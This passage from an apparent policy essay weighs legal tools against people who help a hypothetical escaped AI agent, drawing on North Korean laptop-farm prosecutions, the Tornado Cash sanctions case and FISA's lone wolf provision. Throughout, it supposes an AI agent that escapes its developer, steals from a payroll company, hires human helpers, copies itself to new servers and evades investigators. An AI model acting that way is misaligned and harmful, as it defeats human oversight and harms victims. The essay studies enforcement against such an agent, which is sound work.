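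The seizures are the most immediate gain, and they don't require proof of anyone's state of mind. Each laptop in a farm belongs to a particular employer, so investigators who seize one interrupt a job and learn which company to warn. The searches also yielded records of who paid whom.

The police recovered much less money. In June 2025 the government announced the seizure of 29 bank accounts linked to the Wangs' scheme, which according to the Justice Department held tens of thousands of dollars. The scheme earned more than $5 million. The Wangs had to forfeit $600,000, of which the government had received $400,000 by April 2026. The largest forfeiture from a middleman came from Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to the workers and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. Polish police arrested him in 2024 and he was extradited to the United States, so some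 of the people between the regime and the facilitators can be arrested and prosecuted.

The cases also gave employers better warnings. The FBI's Phoenix office, which investigated Chapman, published advice for personnel departments on spotting North Korean applicants. In July 2026 the United States and allied governments issued a more detailed list of warning signs in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The signs for job platforms include several accounts opened with the same identity document and a payment account in a different name from the user's. Checking for these signs can block a worker even when nobody has found the facilitator.

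### Whether the scheme shrank

Policing local helpers does not seem to have curbed the schemes. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against such groups, told Volz that they had been "increasing both in prevalence and complexity". His company found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026. CrowdStrike's *Have you unknowingly hired a North Korean (DPRK) operative?* reported that the company had alerted just over 200 companies by December 2024. At September's rate, it would find that many cases in a little over three months.

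The comparison overstates the growth if CrowdStrike has become better at finding cases, and a "case" may not be the same as a company alerted. CrowdStrike sells protection against the problem, which gives it a reason to exaggerate, but it also worked with the FBI on the Texas searches and so had some reason to claim success. According to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*, researchers expected the disruption from those searches to be short-lived.

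Figures for the regime's income are too crude to settle the question. Raybould cited a Treasury estimate of more than $800 million for the 2024 fiscal year. In August 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was still using $800 million a year, which looks like the same estimate repeated. The schemes in the Chapman, Wang, Knoot, Prince and Georgia cases, together with one in an Ohio indictment of October 2026, earned about $27 million over several years, less than 4% of the estimate for a single year. Other prosecutions would raise the share, but police would need to find many more helpers like Chapman to make a large difference to the total.

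There is better evidence that the scheme adapted. The FBI believes that organisers now distribute laptops over more addresses, so that one discovery does less damage, according to Fakti.bg's *FBI*. The published results of the searches fit this:

| Search | Addresses | Devices seized | Devices per address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman's home, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 | More than 90 |
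| Three states, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 | About 9 |
| Fourteen states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 | About 6.5 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 | Under 5 |

(The Justice Department's total for June 2025, 29 farms and about 200 computers, appears to add the October 2024 searches to the June ones.) The trend is weak evidence, because investigators may have found the largest farms first and some of the counts include remote-control switches as well as laptops. If it is real, policing has made the scheme less efficient but has also produced more facilitators with only a few laptops each, who are harder to find and can more plausibly claim they suspected nothing.

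Organisers have also changed what they ask people to do. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes an FBI notice about Americans who take drug tests, give fingerprints or appear on camera for the workers. Freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria now do some of the actual work for a fraction of the salary. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, said that more recruitment agencies were vouching for the workers without knowing who they were. Because the help is split up like this, each person sees less of the plan, which is the effect Krook feared from an AI agent.

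The arrests may still have helped. Nobody knows how large the scheme would be if Chapman and the Wangs were still at work, and the sentences probably deterred some would-be facilitators. The FBI's Roman Rozhavsky said after Chapman's sentencing that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". He may well be right that the scheme needs Americans, but the organisers could replace any one of them cheaply, as two of the Georgia men earned only $3,450 and $4,500.

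### How far the comparison goes

Neither North Korea's government nor a runaway AI agent can be arrested, and either can replace a helper who goes to prison. But in the North Korean case human beings commit the fraud, so a helper can be prosecuted for joining in their crime. Because the country is under sanctions, paying its workers may also be unlawful in itself. A prosecutor would have neither advantage in a case involving a runaway agent. Police might still easily get a warrant to search Ruben's accounts once the payroll company had lost its money, since they would not yet need to know whether a person or a program had taken it.

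The two organisers also need their helpers for different lengths of time. A company laptop has to stay plugged in at an American address for as long as the job lasts, so removing the facilitator stops the income. Ruben's agent needs him to open an account and keep paying the bill. If it can then move to machines it has broken into, or use stolen money to hire someone else, arresting him won't stop it. But an agent that needs a steady supply of rented computing power would be about as vulnerable to losing its helper as the North Koreans are.

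A more important difference for the misuse label is that a runaway agent has a developer, which can try to correct the model. The American government has no comparable way to correct North Korea's behaviour. Pursuing facilitators is one of its few options, so modest results may justify the effort. The laptop cases therefore can't show that policing helpers is a good main response to a misaligned AI, even if it is a good main response to North Korea.

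The two efforts could help each other. Chapman's labelled laptops showed investigators which companies she had deceived. Ruben's rented servers might hold the agent's instructions and logs, perhaps even a copy of the model, which would help engineers work out what went wrong. But the police would have to share this evidence, and investigators preparing for a trial tend to be careful with it.

### Recruiting widely

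Fear of prison puts some helpers off, but how much this matters depends partly on how many people the organiser approaches. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of those approached agree to help and that each person decides independently. The chance that 100 people all refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one agrees. With *n* approaches and a rate of agreement *p*, the chance of finding at least one helper is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

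Now suppose prosecutions deter half of those who would have agreed, and 0.5% of the people approached report the offer to someone who can act on it.

| People approached | At least one helper if 1% agree | At least one helper if 0.5% agree | At least one report if 0.5% report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

Deterrence works well against an organiser who can approach only a few people. An organiser who can approach a thousand will almost certainly find a helper even if deterrence halves the share who agree, but someone will almost certainly report the approach too. An AI agent can easily write a thousand messages, so the second case is probably the relevant one.

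This understates the value of deterrence in one respect, because an organiser who needs a single helper will stop at the first yes. If 1% of the people who receive an offer agree to it and 0.5% report it, the organiser has a two in three chance of finding a helper before anybody reports the offer. If prosecutions halve the rate of agreement, that chance falls to one in two, because the organiser has to approach 200 people on average instead of 100, and any of the extra people might call the police. An organiser who needs ten helpers has less than a 2% chance of finding them all before anybody reports an offer, even at the higher rate of agreement.

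The estimated chance of a report depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. They may not, because everybody may receive much the same message. Suppose there is an even chance that the offer looks so ordinary that nobody would report it, and an even chance that it looks odd enough for 1% to do so. The average reporting rate is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one report from 1,000 approaches falls to about 50%, from 99% if people decide independently. A shared influence can also help the police. A well-publicised trial or a platform that blocks the advertisement affects everyone at once, and might cut off recruitment for a while.

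Organisers also choose whom to approach. Greig reports that the FBI has seen North Korean workers discuss where to find Americans "facing financial stress". Some workers pose as East Asians who need a temporary presence in the United States, and others as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. People who need the money and believe the story are more likely to agree and less likely to report it. Some who later want to get out may be afraid to. According to the FBI, organisers have sent people to facilitators' homes to intimidate them.

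The real schemes lasted much longer than we would expect from the 99% in the table. Prosecutors allege that the one in the Ohio indictment ran from 2019 until about July 2025. They also allege that its organisers had an American facilitator pay for advertisements to recruit actors for job interviews. The Wangs' network lasted about three years. An employer made the complaint in Chapman's case, and CrowdStrike helped the FBI find the network in Texas. Either very few of the people approached reported anything, or their reports had no effect.

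Prosecution may keep the number of reports down. A facilitator who has hosted a laptop for a month before working out who is behind it has to confess to a crime to report the scheme. Promising leniency to those who come forward early would give up some deterrence, but deterrence achieves little if an organiser can approach a thousand people. The warnings in Texas offered some leniency by giving facilitators a chance to stop, but the FBI issued them only after it had found the laptops, when it no longer needed anyone to report them.

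## Tornado Cash: sanctions against software and against the people behind it

Prosecuting Ruben for helping with a crime is difficult when the only possible criminal is an AI agent. Sanctions could avoid this difficulty. If a government could put the agent on a sanctions list, Ruben would break the law just by renting it a server. The US Treasury tried something similar in August 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service built around software that ran by itself.

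### A service nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on the Ethereum network, which permanently publishes every transfer, so anyone who knows who owns a wallet can follow that person's money. Judge Don Willett explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) how the mixer prevents this. A user deposits, say, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) in a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret key. The key later releases 100 ether from the pool to a different wallet, and nothing in the public record connects the deposit to the withdrawal. This works only if other people also use the pool, because a withdrawal from a pool with one user can easily be traced to that user.

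The pools are *smart contracts*, programs stored on the network that run whenever a user sends them money or a key. The developers could change them at first, but in 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which permanently removed anyone's power to alter or delete at least twenty of the programs, including the pools. Co-founder Roman Semenov later told an interviewer that they had designed the system to be "unstoppable", according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022).

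People still ran the parts around the pools, including a website. There were also "relayers", who took a cut for paying the network's fee on behalf of users who didn't want to reveal themselves by paying it. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on new projects through a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), a body that makes decisions by online vote, but they could not change the pools.

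### The listing and the lawsuit

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the U.S. Treasury, added Tornado Cash to its main sanctions list. U.S. Treasury (2022) claimed that criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The $7 billion probably includes lawful deposits, since American prosecutors later alleged about $1 billion of laundering. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) that OFAC had never before listed a software protocol that was not an organisation. In November OFAC replaced the listing with a new one, which covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an organisation run through its DAO.

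The pools kept running, and anybody could still use them, including the North Korean hackers. Law-abiding people had more to worry about, because nobody can refuse a transfer on Ethereum. Jerry Brito, who then ran the advocacy group Coin Center, pointed out in Fortune's *US Treasury Sanctions Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) that a person who received a few unwanted dollars from the mixer would technically be in breach of the sanctions. He also expected somebody to re-release the code under a new name, though the copy would take a while to attract deposits.

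Even so, the listing reduced use of the mixer. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that deposits fell by about two-thirds in the following month. A mixer hides money less well when fewer people use it, so the Treasury could damage the service by scaring off users, even without control over the code. A runaway AI agent doesn't depend on having many users in this way.

Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had donated to Ukraine through the mixer because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. The users lost in a federal court in Texas but won on appeal in November 2024.

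The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". On appeal, a unanimous Fifth Circuit panel held that Tornado Cash's pools are not property. Judge Willett wrote that property has to be capable of being owned, and that an owner can normally keep other people out, which nobody can do with the pools.

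The Treasury relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools deals with nobody. He also held that a service involves human effort, and that the pools are only a tool for providing one. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer on its owner's behalf. Willett rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, and the pools do not.

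He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could list, or whether it had an "interest" in the code. He accepted that the ruling meant some dangerous technology could not be sanctioned, and said that changing the statute was up to Congress.

The Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", as Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reported. The same day, the Treasury argued in its *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court that there was nothing left to decide. The judge disagreed and in April barred the government from enforcing the listing. It had been in force for more than two and a half years before its removal, so a listing can last for years even if a court eventually strikes it down.

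### The founders

The ruling protected code that no one controls but did little for the people who wrote it. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* noted that Semenov stayed on the sanctions list. Two other mixers, Blender.io and Sinbad.io, also stayed on it, according to *A Whirlwind of Change* by Greenbacker, Hutchison and Turnbull.

Roman Storm, a second founder, went on trial in New York in 2025. Prosecutors concentrated on what the founders had gone on running, such as the website and the relayer system, and on the money they had made from it. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* gives the outcome on each count:

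| Charge | Result in August 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Conspiracy to launder money | The jury could not agree |
| Conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to violate sanctions | The jury could not agree |

At trial, the second charge was about moving money that Storm knew to be criminal, although its name suggests a paperwork offence. Prosecutors had already dropped the part about failing to register. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, had also rejected Storm's argument that a business must control its customers' money to count as a money transmitter. Storm was convicted, although the lack of control had defeated the sanctions in the Fifth Circuit.

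Storm then asked Failla to acquit him on all counts. His lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool did not make him responsible for the criminals who used it, and that a conviction would punish him for publishing software. Prosecutors replied that he had helped launderers and profited from them. Failla heard the arguments in April 2026 and did not rule that day (Protos, *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*). Storm was free on $2 million bail, and prosecutors had asked for a retrial of the two undecided counts in October. The sanctions charge can stand even though Tornado Cash was delisted, because the Lazarus Group has itself been on the sanctions list since 2019.

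A Dutch court convicted the third founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months. It found that users had laundered over $2 billion with the tool he had developed and maintained, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*. His appeal was still going on in 2026.

The Dutch court found that Pertsev had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that deposits came from crime, according to the translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. It did not need to find that he wanted criminals to use the pools. A court applying the same test to Ruben could probably convict him more easily than an American or English court could, because he handed servers to an AI system that was on the run and needed money. However,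 humans had stolen the ether in Pertsev's case, so the Dutch judges did not have to decide whether an AI system's theft counts as a crime.

### Could a sanctions order name an AI system?

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under Executive Order 13694, which deals with foreign hacking and lets the Treasury list a "person". OFAC's regulations define a person as an individual or an entity, and an entity as "a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup, or other organization". Ruben's agent is not an individual. A government lawyer might call a thousand cooperating copies of it a "group", but the rest of the list, like the one in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers only people and their organisations. The Texas court accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity, but the court could point to its founders, developers and token holders, and a runaway agent with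 no supporters has no such people.

The agent fits the term "property" more easily. Its weights are a file on a machine, the developer owns the rights in them and never agreed to give them up, and whoever owns the machine can switch it off. That makes the agent much more like the vending machine than the pools, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would not stop the Treasury from treating the weights as property. The reasoning might help somebody who deals in a model that its developer has published for anyone to download, since the developer can no longer keep people out. The 1977 Act also bars the President from restricting trade in "informational materials", which might include a published model. No court has decided either point.

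The trouble is that the Act covers only property in which a foreigner has an "interest". If an American company built the agent, the weights are American property. The agent can't have an interest of its own, because software cannot own anything. The money in its wallet still belongs to the payroll company the agent robbed.

If Ruben is a foreigner, his claim to a tenth of the earnings could supply the missing interest. OFAC defines an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", which should be wide enough to cover his claim. If the Treasury listed him, it could argue that the wallet holding those earnings was blocked as well.

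### Could a terrorist listing?

A terrorist listing would expose helpers to much heavier penalties. Section 2339B of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation. This covers money, false identity documents, communications equipment and almost any service, so renting servers to one would qualify. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the helper need only know that the organisation is listed or engages in terrorism, and need not intend to further terrorism. Prosecutors also don't have to show that an attack took place.

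The Secretary of State can list only a "foreign organization" that engages in terrorist activity, or has the capability and intent to, and that threatens Americans or national security. The listing provision does not define "organization". A neighbouring part of immigration law uses the phrase "a group of two or more individuals, whether organized or not", and an individual in that sense is a human being. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 does define the term, to include "any association or combination of persons". An agent built in California would also have difficulty qualifying as foreign. The payroll theft would not be terrorist activity under the American definition, which covers hijacking, assassination, bombing and similar violence.

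Congress amended surveillance law in 2004 to deal with foreign terrorists who belong to no group, but it did not make a similar change to section 2339B. An older offence, section 2339A, does not require the support to go to an organisation. It applies to anyone who provides support knowing or intending that it will be used for any of a list of serious crimes, including making biological weapons and some damaging computer attacks. That would fit a committed supporter who buys laboratory equipment for an agent that has explained what the equipment is for. The defence would argue that the statute requires "a violation" of some other law, and that software cannot violate one. A prosecutor could avoid that argument if the supporter did some of the forbidden work herself.

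### The people, companies and wallets within reach

The sanctions order is more useful against those around the agent. It covers anyone who has "materially assisted" a harmful *cyber-enabled activity*, roughly hacking, that comes from abroad. The assistance has to be to the activity, and the order doesn't require a guilty principal offender. It also contains no mental element, so the Treasury wouldn't have to prove what Ruben knew. The Treasury would have to show that the activity came substantially from outside the United States, for which foreign servers might be enough. It would also have to show that the activity posed a significant threat to the United States, and the robbery of one payroll company may be too small to qualify.

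An American Ruben is now out of reach, because in June 2025 President Trump narrowed the order to foreign persons. For a non-American one, or for others who help the agent, the position is roughly this:

| Target | Can the Treasury list it under the order? | What the agent would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | Probably not, because it is neither an individual nor an organisation | Nothing |
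| A foreign helper | Yes, if the hacking is serious enough | That helper's accounts with American banks and cloud providers |
| A foreign company that hosts the agent | Yes, on the same condition | Possibly all its machines there, if the company gives in |
| A foreign group of supporters | Yes, as an association | Their money, and help from anyone who fears the list |
| A wallet | Only as the property of somebody on the list | The ability to cash out through exchanges that check addresses |

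Companies that rent out servers are probably the most promising targets. In February 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company, for renting servers to the LockBit ransomware group, and in July it sanctioned another host, Aeza Group. A hosting company has customers, staff and bank accounts to lose, and it can turn an agent off. Sanctions also apply automatically to any firm at least half owned by sanctioned persons, so a host cannot escape them by setting up a subsidiary. But a company whose business is sheltering criminals may accept these losses, and an agent that has warning can copy itself elsewhere.

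Wallets are harder to block, since an agent can create a new one in a second. But many criminals hold *stablecoins*, tokens worth a dollar each, and the companies that issue them can freeze the tokens at a given address. Circle, which issues one of the largest stablecoins, froze tokens at the Tornado Cash addresses soon after the 2022 listing. Issuers could do the same to an agent's wallet at the request of the police, without a listing.

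Treating helpers as misusers therefore gives enforcers some extra tools when the helpers are foreign and the damage is large. The tools also catch people who deserve it less. Under the order's wording, a freelancer in Manila who set up a server for what he thought was a web shop has assisted the activity. He could ask OFAC to take him off the sanctions list, but that might take years, and no American company could pay him in the meantime.

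Sanctions could also hinder repairs to the AI system. Suppose the agent had escaped from a foreign developer, and the Treasury sanctioned the developer for letting it escape. American engineers would then need a licence to work with the people who know most about how the company trained the model. The Treasury describes the aim of sanctions as "to bring about a positive change in behavior". Sanctions might change how the developer behaves, but not how the escaped agent does.

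### What a new listing power would have to define

Willett suggested that Congress could change the law. A statute can name software, as the 2024 law on TikTok did. It barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app while its Chinese owner kept control. The law placed its duties on companies, so it did not have to treat the app as a person. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, although President Trump then repeatedly put off enforcing it. Congress could similarly forbid anyone to supply a listed AI system with computing power, money, accounts or identity documents.

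The statute would have to specify exactly what it lists. TikTok is one product with one owner, but a runaway agent may exist in many copies. A digital fingerprint of the model file would soon be out of date, because a little further training changes the weights. Listing the model by name would also cover the copies that the developer's paying customers use lawfully. The statute would probably have to describe copies running without the permission of anyone entitled to run them, and a cloud provider often can't tell from outside whether a copy has that permission.

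"Misaligned" would be a poor legal test for listing an AI agent, because officials would have to establish what the agent was aiming at and whether somebody had secretly given it that goal. A simpler test would be whether the developer, or another responsible person, can still stop the system. That test would also cover an agent that a supporter had deliberately released, so the government could act without first deciding whether the case was misuse or misalignment.

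The law would have to require that helpers knew they were dealing with a listed system, or it would be as hard on honest gig workers as the strict liability that Krook proposes. That requirement would let some helpers who ask no questions escape liability. Developers, safety researchers and police would need an exemption to run and study captured copies. Someone, presumably the developer, would also need the right to challenge a mistaken listing. And because the 1977 Act is limited to foreign threats, a power over an American company's software would need a different constitutional basis, and would probably face free-speech objections. The Tornado Cash users lost on a free-speech objection in Texas and did not appeal that part, so the higher court never considered it.

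Congress could also, without creating a list, make it a crime to knowingly provide computing power or accounts to an AI system operating outside its developer's control. Ruben would be guilty on the day he rented the first server, before the agent had robbed anyone. A list would add public notice, which matters more for banks and cloud providers than for Ruben, because they have never exchanged a message with the agent and can't turn it away if they don't know it is a customer.

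## The "lone wolf" surveillance provision: intelligence powers when no foreign organisation is involved

Before a government can charge or sanction a helper, it has to find him. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) gives investigators surveillance powers that don't depend on anybody having committed a crime. They can ask a special court, which hears only the government's side, for permission to tap a target's communications or secretly search his property. After an ordinary criminal wiretap, the government generally has to tell the target about it within about 90 days. FISA has no similar rule (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

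In return, the government needs probable cause, meaning solid grounds, to believe its target is a "foreign power" or an "agent of a foreign power". Ruben's client is neither a country nor a terrorist group. Congress once dropped part of this requirement for suspected terrorists with no known group behind them, and it could do something similar for people who help a runaway AI system.

### What counts as a foreign power

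The definitions in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* cover seven kinds of foreign power:

1. a foreign government or any part of one
2. a faction of a foreign nation, unless it consists substantially of Americans
3. an entity that a foreign government openly acknowledges it controls
4. a group engaged in international terrorism or preparing for it
5. a political organisation based abroad, unless it consists substantially of Americans
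6. an entity that a foreign government controls, whether or not it admits this
7. an entity engaged in the international spread of weapons of mass destruction, unless it consists substantially of Americans

"Americans" here means what the Act calls *United States persons*, mainly citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the country. They count as agents of a foreign power only if they knowingly do certain things on its behalf, such as spying, sabotage or terrorism, or knowingly help somebody who does. The definition is broader for other people, so a foreigner who works for a foreign government's office in the United States counts as its agent even without doing anything wrong.

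### Moussaoui's laptop

On 16 August 2001, FBI and immigration agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national, on an immigration violation. Flight school instructors had reported him as suspicious (Bellia, 2005, *The "Lone Wolf" Amendment and the Future of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Law*). The agents suspected that he was planning an attack with an airliner and wanted a FISA order to search his laptop. The FBI never applied for one, apparently because it concluded that it couldn't tie him to any identifiable terrorist group. The September 11 attacks came less than four weeks after his detention. According to Liu, it is unclear whether a search would have prevented or reduced them.

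Congress responded in December 2004 with what is known as the *lone wolf* provision. It expanded the definition of an agent of a foreign power to include any non-American who "engages in international terrorism" or prepares for it. The government no longer had to connect the target to a group or show that a foreign power was involved.

The Justice Department admitted in 2009 that it had never used the power, and Hinnen (2011), in *Statement of Todd Hinnen, Acting Assistant Attorney General for National Security*, told a House subcommittee the same thing. In November 2019, almost fifteen years after Congress passed the provision, officials from the Justice Department, the FBI and the National Security Agency said it still had not been used, but asked Congress to keep it (Wiegmann, Orlando and Morgan, 2019, *Joint Statement for the Record*). They argued that terrorist groups increasingly tried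 to inspire attacks without directing them, and that the lack of use showed the government would use the power only where necessary.

Their testimony also suggests a less flattering explanation. To prove that somebody is engaged in international terrorism, the government "must know a great deal about the target", including his purpose and plans, and investigators who know that much can probably get an ordinary search warrant. Critics had similarly argued that the FBI could lawfully have searched Moussaoui's laptop under FISA as it stood or with a criminal warrant.

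The provision lapsed on 15 March 2020, along with two other FISA powers. The old rules still apply to investigations that began before then and to offences that occurred before then. The Department of Justice (2020) told two senators in a letter that October that it had used this exception for business records and for "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target from one provider to another. The letter did not mention any use against a lone wolf.

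A similar but less well-known provision is still in force. In 2008 Congress expanded the definition of "agent of a foreign power" to include any non-American who engages in the international spread of weapons of mass destruction, again without requiring a link to a foreign power. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1801 (Definitions)* lists further changes in 2015 and 2024. Congress has thus expanded these definitions repeatedly, and a clause about runaway AI would not be a great departure.

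### Would Ruben qualify?

Suppose Ruben is an American citizen living in Denver. The lone wolf provision would not have covered him even before it lapsed, because it applied only to non-Americans. He could be an agent of a foreign power only by acting for one or by helping somebody who did. The AI that hired him is not a government or a political organisation. It isn't a terrorist group either, because international terrorism requires acts that are violent or dangerous to human life, and robbing a payroll company doesn't meet that requirement.

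If a foreign government had taken control of the agent, the agent might be an "entity" of the sixth kind, and Ruben might be helping a foreign power's espionage. Investigators might suspect this at first, because North Korean hackers also steal money through rented servers. But suspicion falls short of probable cause, and it would weaken as the evidence pointed to an AI system acting alone.

The seventh kind of foreign power might include an AI system that set out to make a biological weapon. A government lawyer could argue that the system is an "entity" not composed of Americans, because it isn't composed of people at all, and ask for permission to tap the servers it uses. No published decision settles the point, and the argument faces the same objection as under the sanctions rules, that an "entity" is an organisation. If the argument succeeded, investigators could target the system directly,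 and Ruben's citizenship would matter much less.

Suppose Ruben is a foreigner living in Manila. The lone wolf provision would still not have covered him, because the theft wasn't terrorism. The surviving weapons clause would cover him only if he helped with something like the biological weapon. His residence abroad would matter more under another part of FISA, Section 702, which let the government collect foreigners' communications from American phone, email and cloud companies without an individual court order. The target had to be a non-American reasonably believed to be abroad, but did not have to be an agent of a foreign power.

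Under Section 702, the government still had to be seeking *foreign intelligence information*, which includes information about a "foreign territory" that relates to American security. Information about servers in the Philippines running an escaped AI system could well qualify. The FISA court approves broad categories of collection once a year, and one might cover, for example, foreign hackers who target critical infrastructure (Defense One, 2026). The categories are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any would include Ruben.

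Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, a week after the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a renewal. But the court had approved the latest categories in March, and under the transition rules that approval stays in force until its own expiry date. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November, supporters in Congress were trying to attach a renewal to a larger bill, and Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reported that one senior senator doubted it could pass that year.

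If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the approval runs out. Each order requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Ruben would then be about as hard to reach under FISA in Manila as in Denver. The agencies could still collect his communications outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, which doesn't involve the FISA court, but they could not use it to make an American email company hand over his messages.

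### Powers that need no foreign power

Ordinary criminal investigators don't have to show that anybody is foreign. Their main tools, from the easiest to obtain to the hardest, are these:

| Tool | What investigators need | What it could give them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grand jury subpoena | Relevance to a criminal investigation | Ruben's account details and payment records |
| Order for live traffic data (a "pen register") | A sworn statement that the data is relevant to a criminal investigation | The addresses Ruben's devices exchange messages with |
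| Stored-communications order (section 2703 of Title 18) | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to the case | Past login and connection records |
| Search warrant | Probable cause that the place or account holds evidence of a crime | Stored messages and the contents of the servers |
| Wiretap | Probable cause that an individual is committing a qualifying crime, and reason to think ordinary methods will not work | Calls and messages as they happen |

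The wiretap law lists the crimes that can justify intercepting telephone calls, including serious computer crime, wire fraud and money laundering. For written electronic messages, any federal felony qualifies. An American provider must comply with a stored-communications order or warrant even when its customer lives abroad, so these tools could also be used on Ruben in Manila.

A wiretap requires an "individual" who is committing the crime, and an AI system is not one. Investigators could meet this requirement by pointing to Ruben's own fraud, if he lied to the cloud providers. Search warrants are easier to get, because police can search the property of someone who is not a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed a search of a student newspaper's offices for photographs of a crime that the paper had no part in. Investigators could therefore seek a warrant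 for an unwitting worker's account without treating the worker as a misuser.

These tools have a more serious weakness early on, because nobody may have committed a crime in the two weeks between the rental and the break-in. The Department of Justice described the same problem in 2020, writing that some national security investigations of foreigners involve no criminal activity, so criminal powers aren't available. FISA's own orders for business records would not help much either. Since the 2020 lapse, they have reached only airlines and other carriers, hotels, physical storage companies and vehicle rental firms. The government could use one to learn about a van Ruben had rented, but not a server, and only if it had reason to believe that he was an agent of a foreign power.

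Congress could fill this gap with a new surveillance category, but the new crime suggested earlier as an alternative to a sanctions list would do much the same. If knowingly supplying a runaway AI system were a felony, investigators could get warrants and wiretaps from the start, under rules that courts already understand. That seems a better use of the misuse label than copying the lone wolf provision.

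### What watching Ruben would reveal

Dropping the requirement for an organisation made sense for a lone terrorist because he knows his own plan, so his messages or laptop might reveal the target and the date. Ruben doesn't know the agent's plan. If investigators had read everything the two wrote to each other before the break-in, they would have learned that an escaped AI system wanted servers and was willing to pay a tenth of its earnings, but nothing about the payroll company, because the agent hadn't told Ruben about it.

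Human criminals also keep things from their helpers, but gang members usually discuss the plan among themselves, and investigators can work their way from a helper to one of those members. An agent can do all of its planning on its own servers and give each helper a single task. A lone wolf clause for helpers that kept the old standard would have a similar problem, because the government would have to show the purpose and plans behind Ruben's work before it could watch him, and those belong to the agent.

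Watching him could still be very useful for finding the agent. His invoices show which machines he rented and which data centres they are in. Login records may show which other computers the agent connects from, and his share of the earnings comes from a wallet that investigators can trace. Once investigators had copied the servers, they could look for connections to other copies of the agent. If an agent has escaped its developer's network, its dealings with people who have to use their real names may be among the best traces it leaves.

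Most of this information is in records, not the contents of messages, so investigators can get it with the less demanding tools in the table. But it goes out of date quickly, because the agent could route its traffic through other people's computers or move to new machines while investigators wait for a provider to reply.

Ruben could also let investigators read his messages, since federal law allows monitoring when one party to a conversation consents. They could then have him ask the agent questions, such as why it wanted a server in a particular country, which they couldn't do with a secret wiretap. He is more likely to consent if he expects lenient treatment, so a policy of prosecuting every helper as a misuser could deprive investigators of their best source.

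Civil-liberties advocates object that powers of this kind spread. Liu quotes Senator Russ Feingold's warning that an early version of the lone wolf provision would make FISA "a substitute for some of our most important criminal laws". In November 2026 more than two dozen groups claimed in a letter that the government had used Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. Hinnen replied to such worries about the lone wolf provision that it applied only to non-Americans and required the FISA court's approval. That answer is good for a power that needs a separate order for each target, but weaker for Section 702, which doesn't need one. It would also be weaker for a new power over people in contact with a runaway AI, because an agent that wrote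 to a thousand freelancers would bring all of them within the power's reach, including those who never replied.

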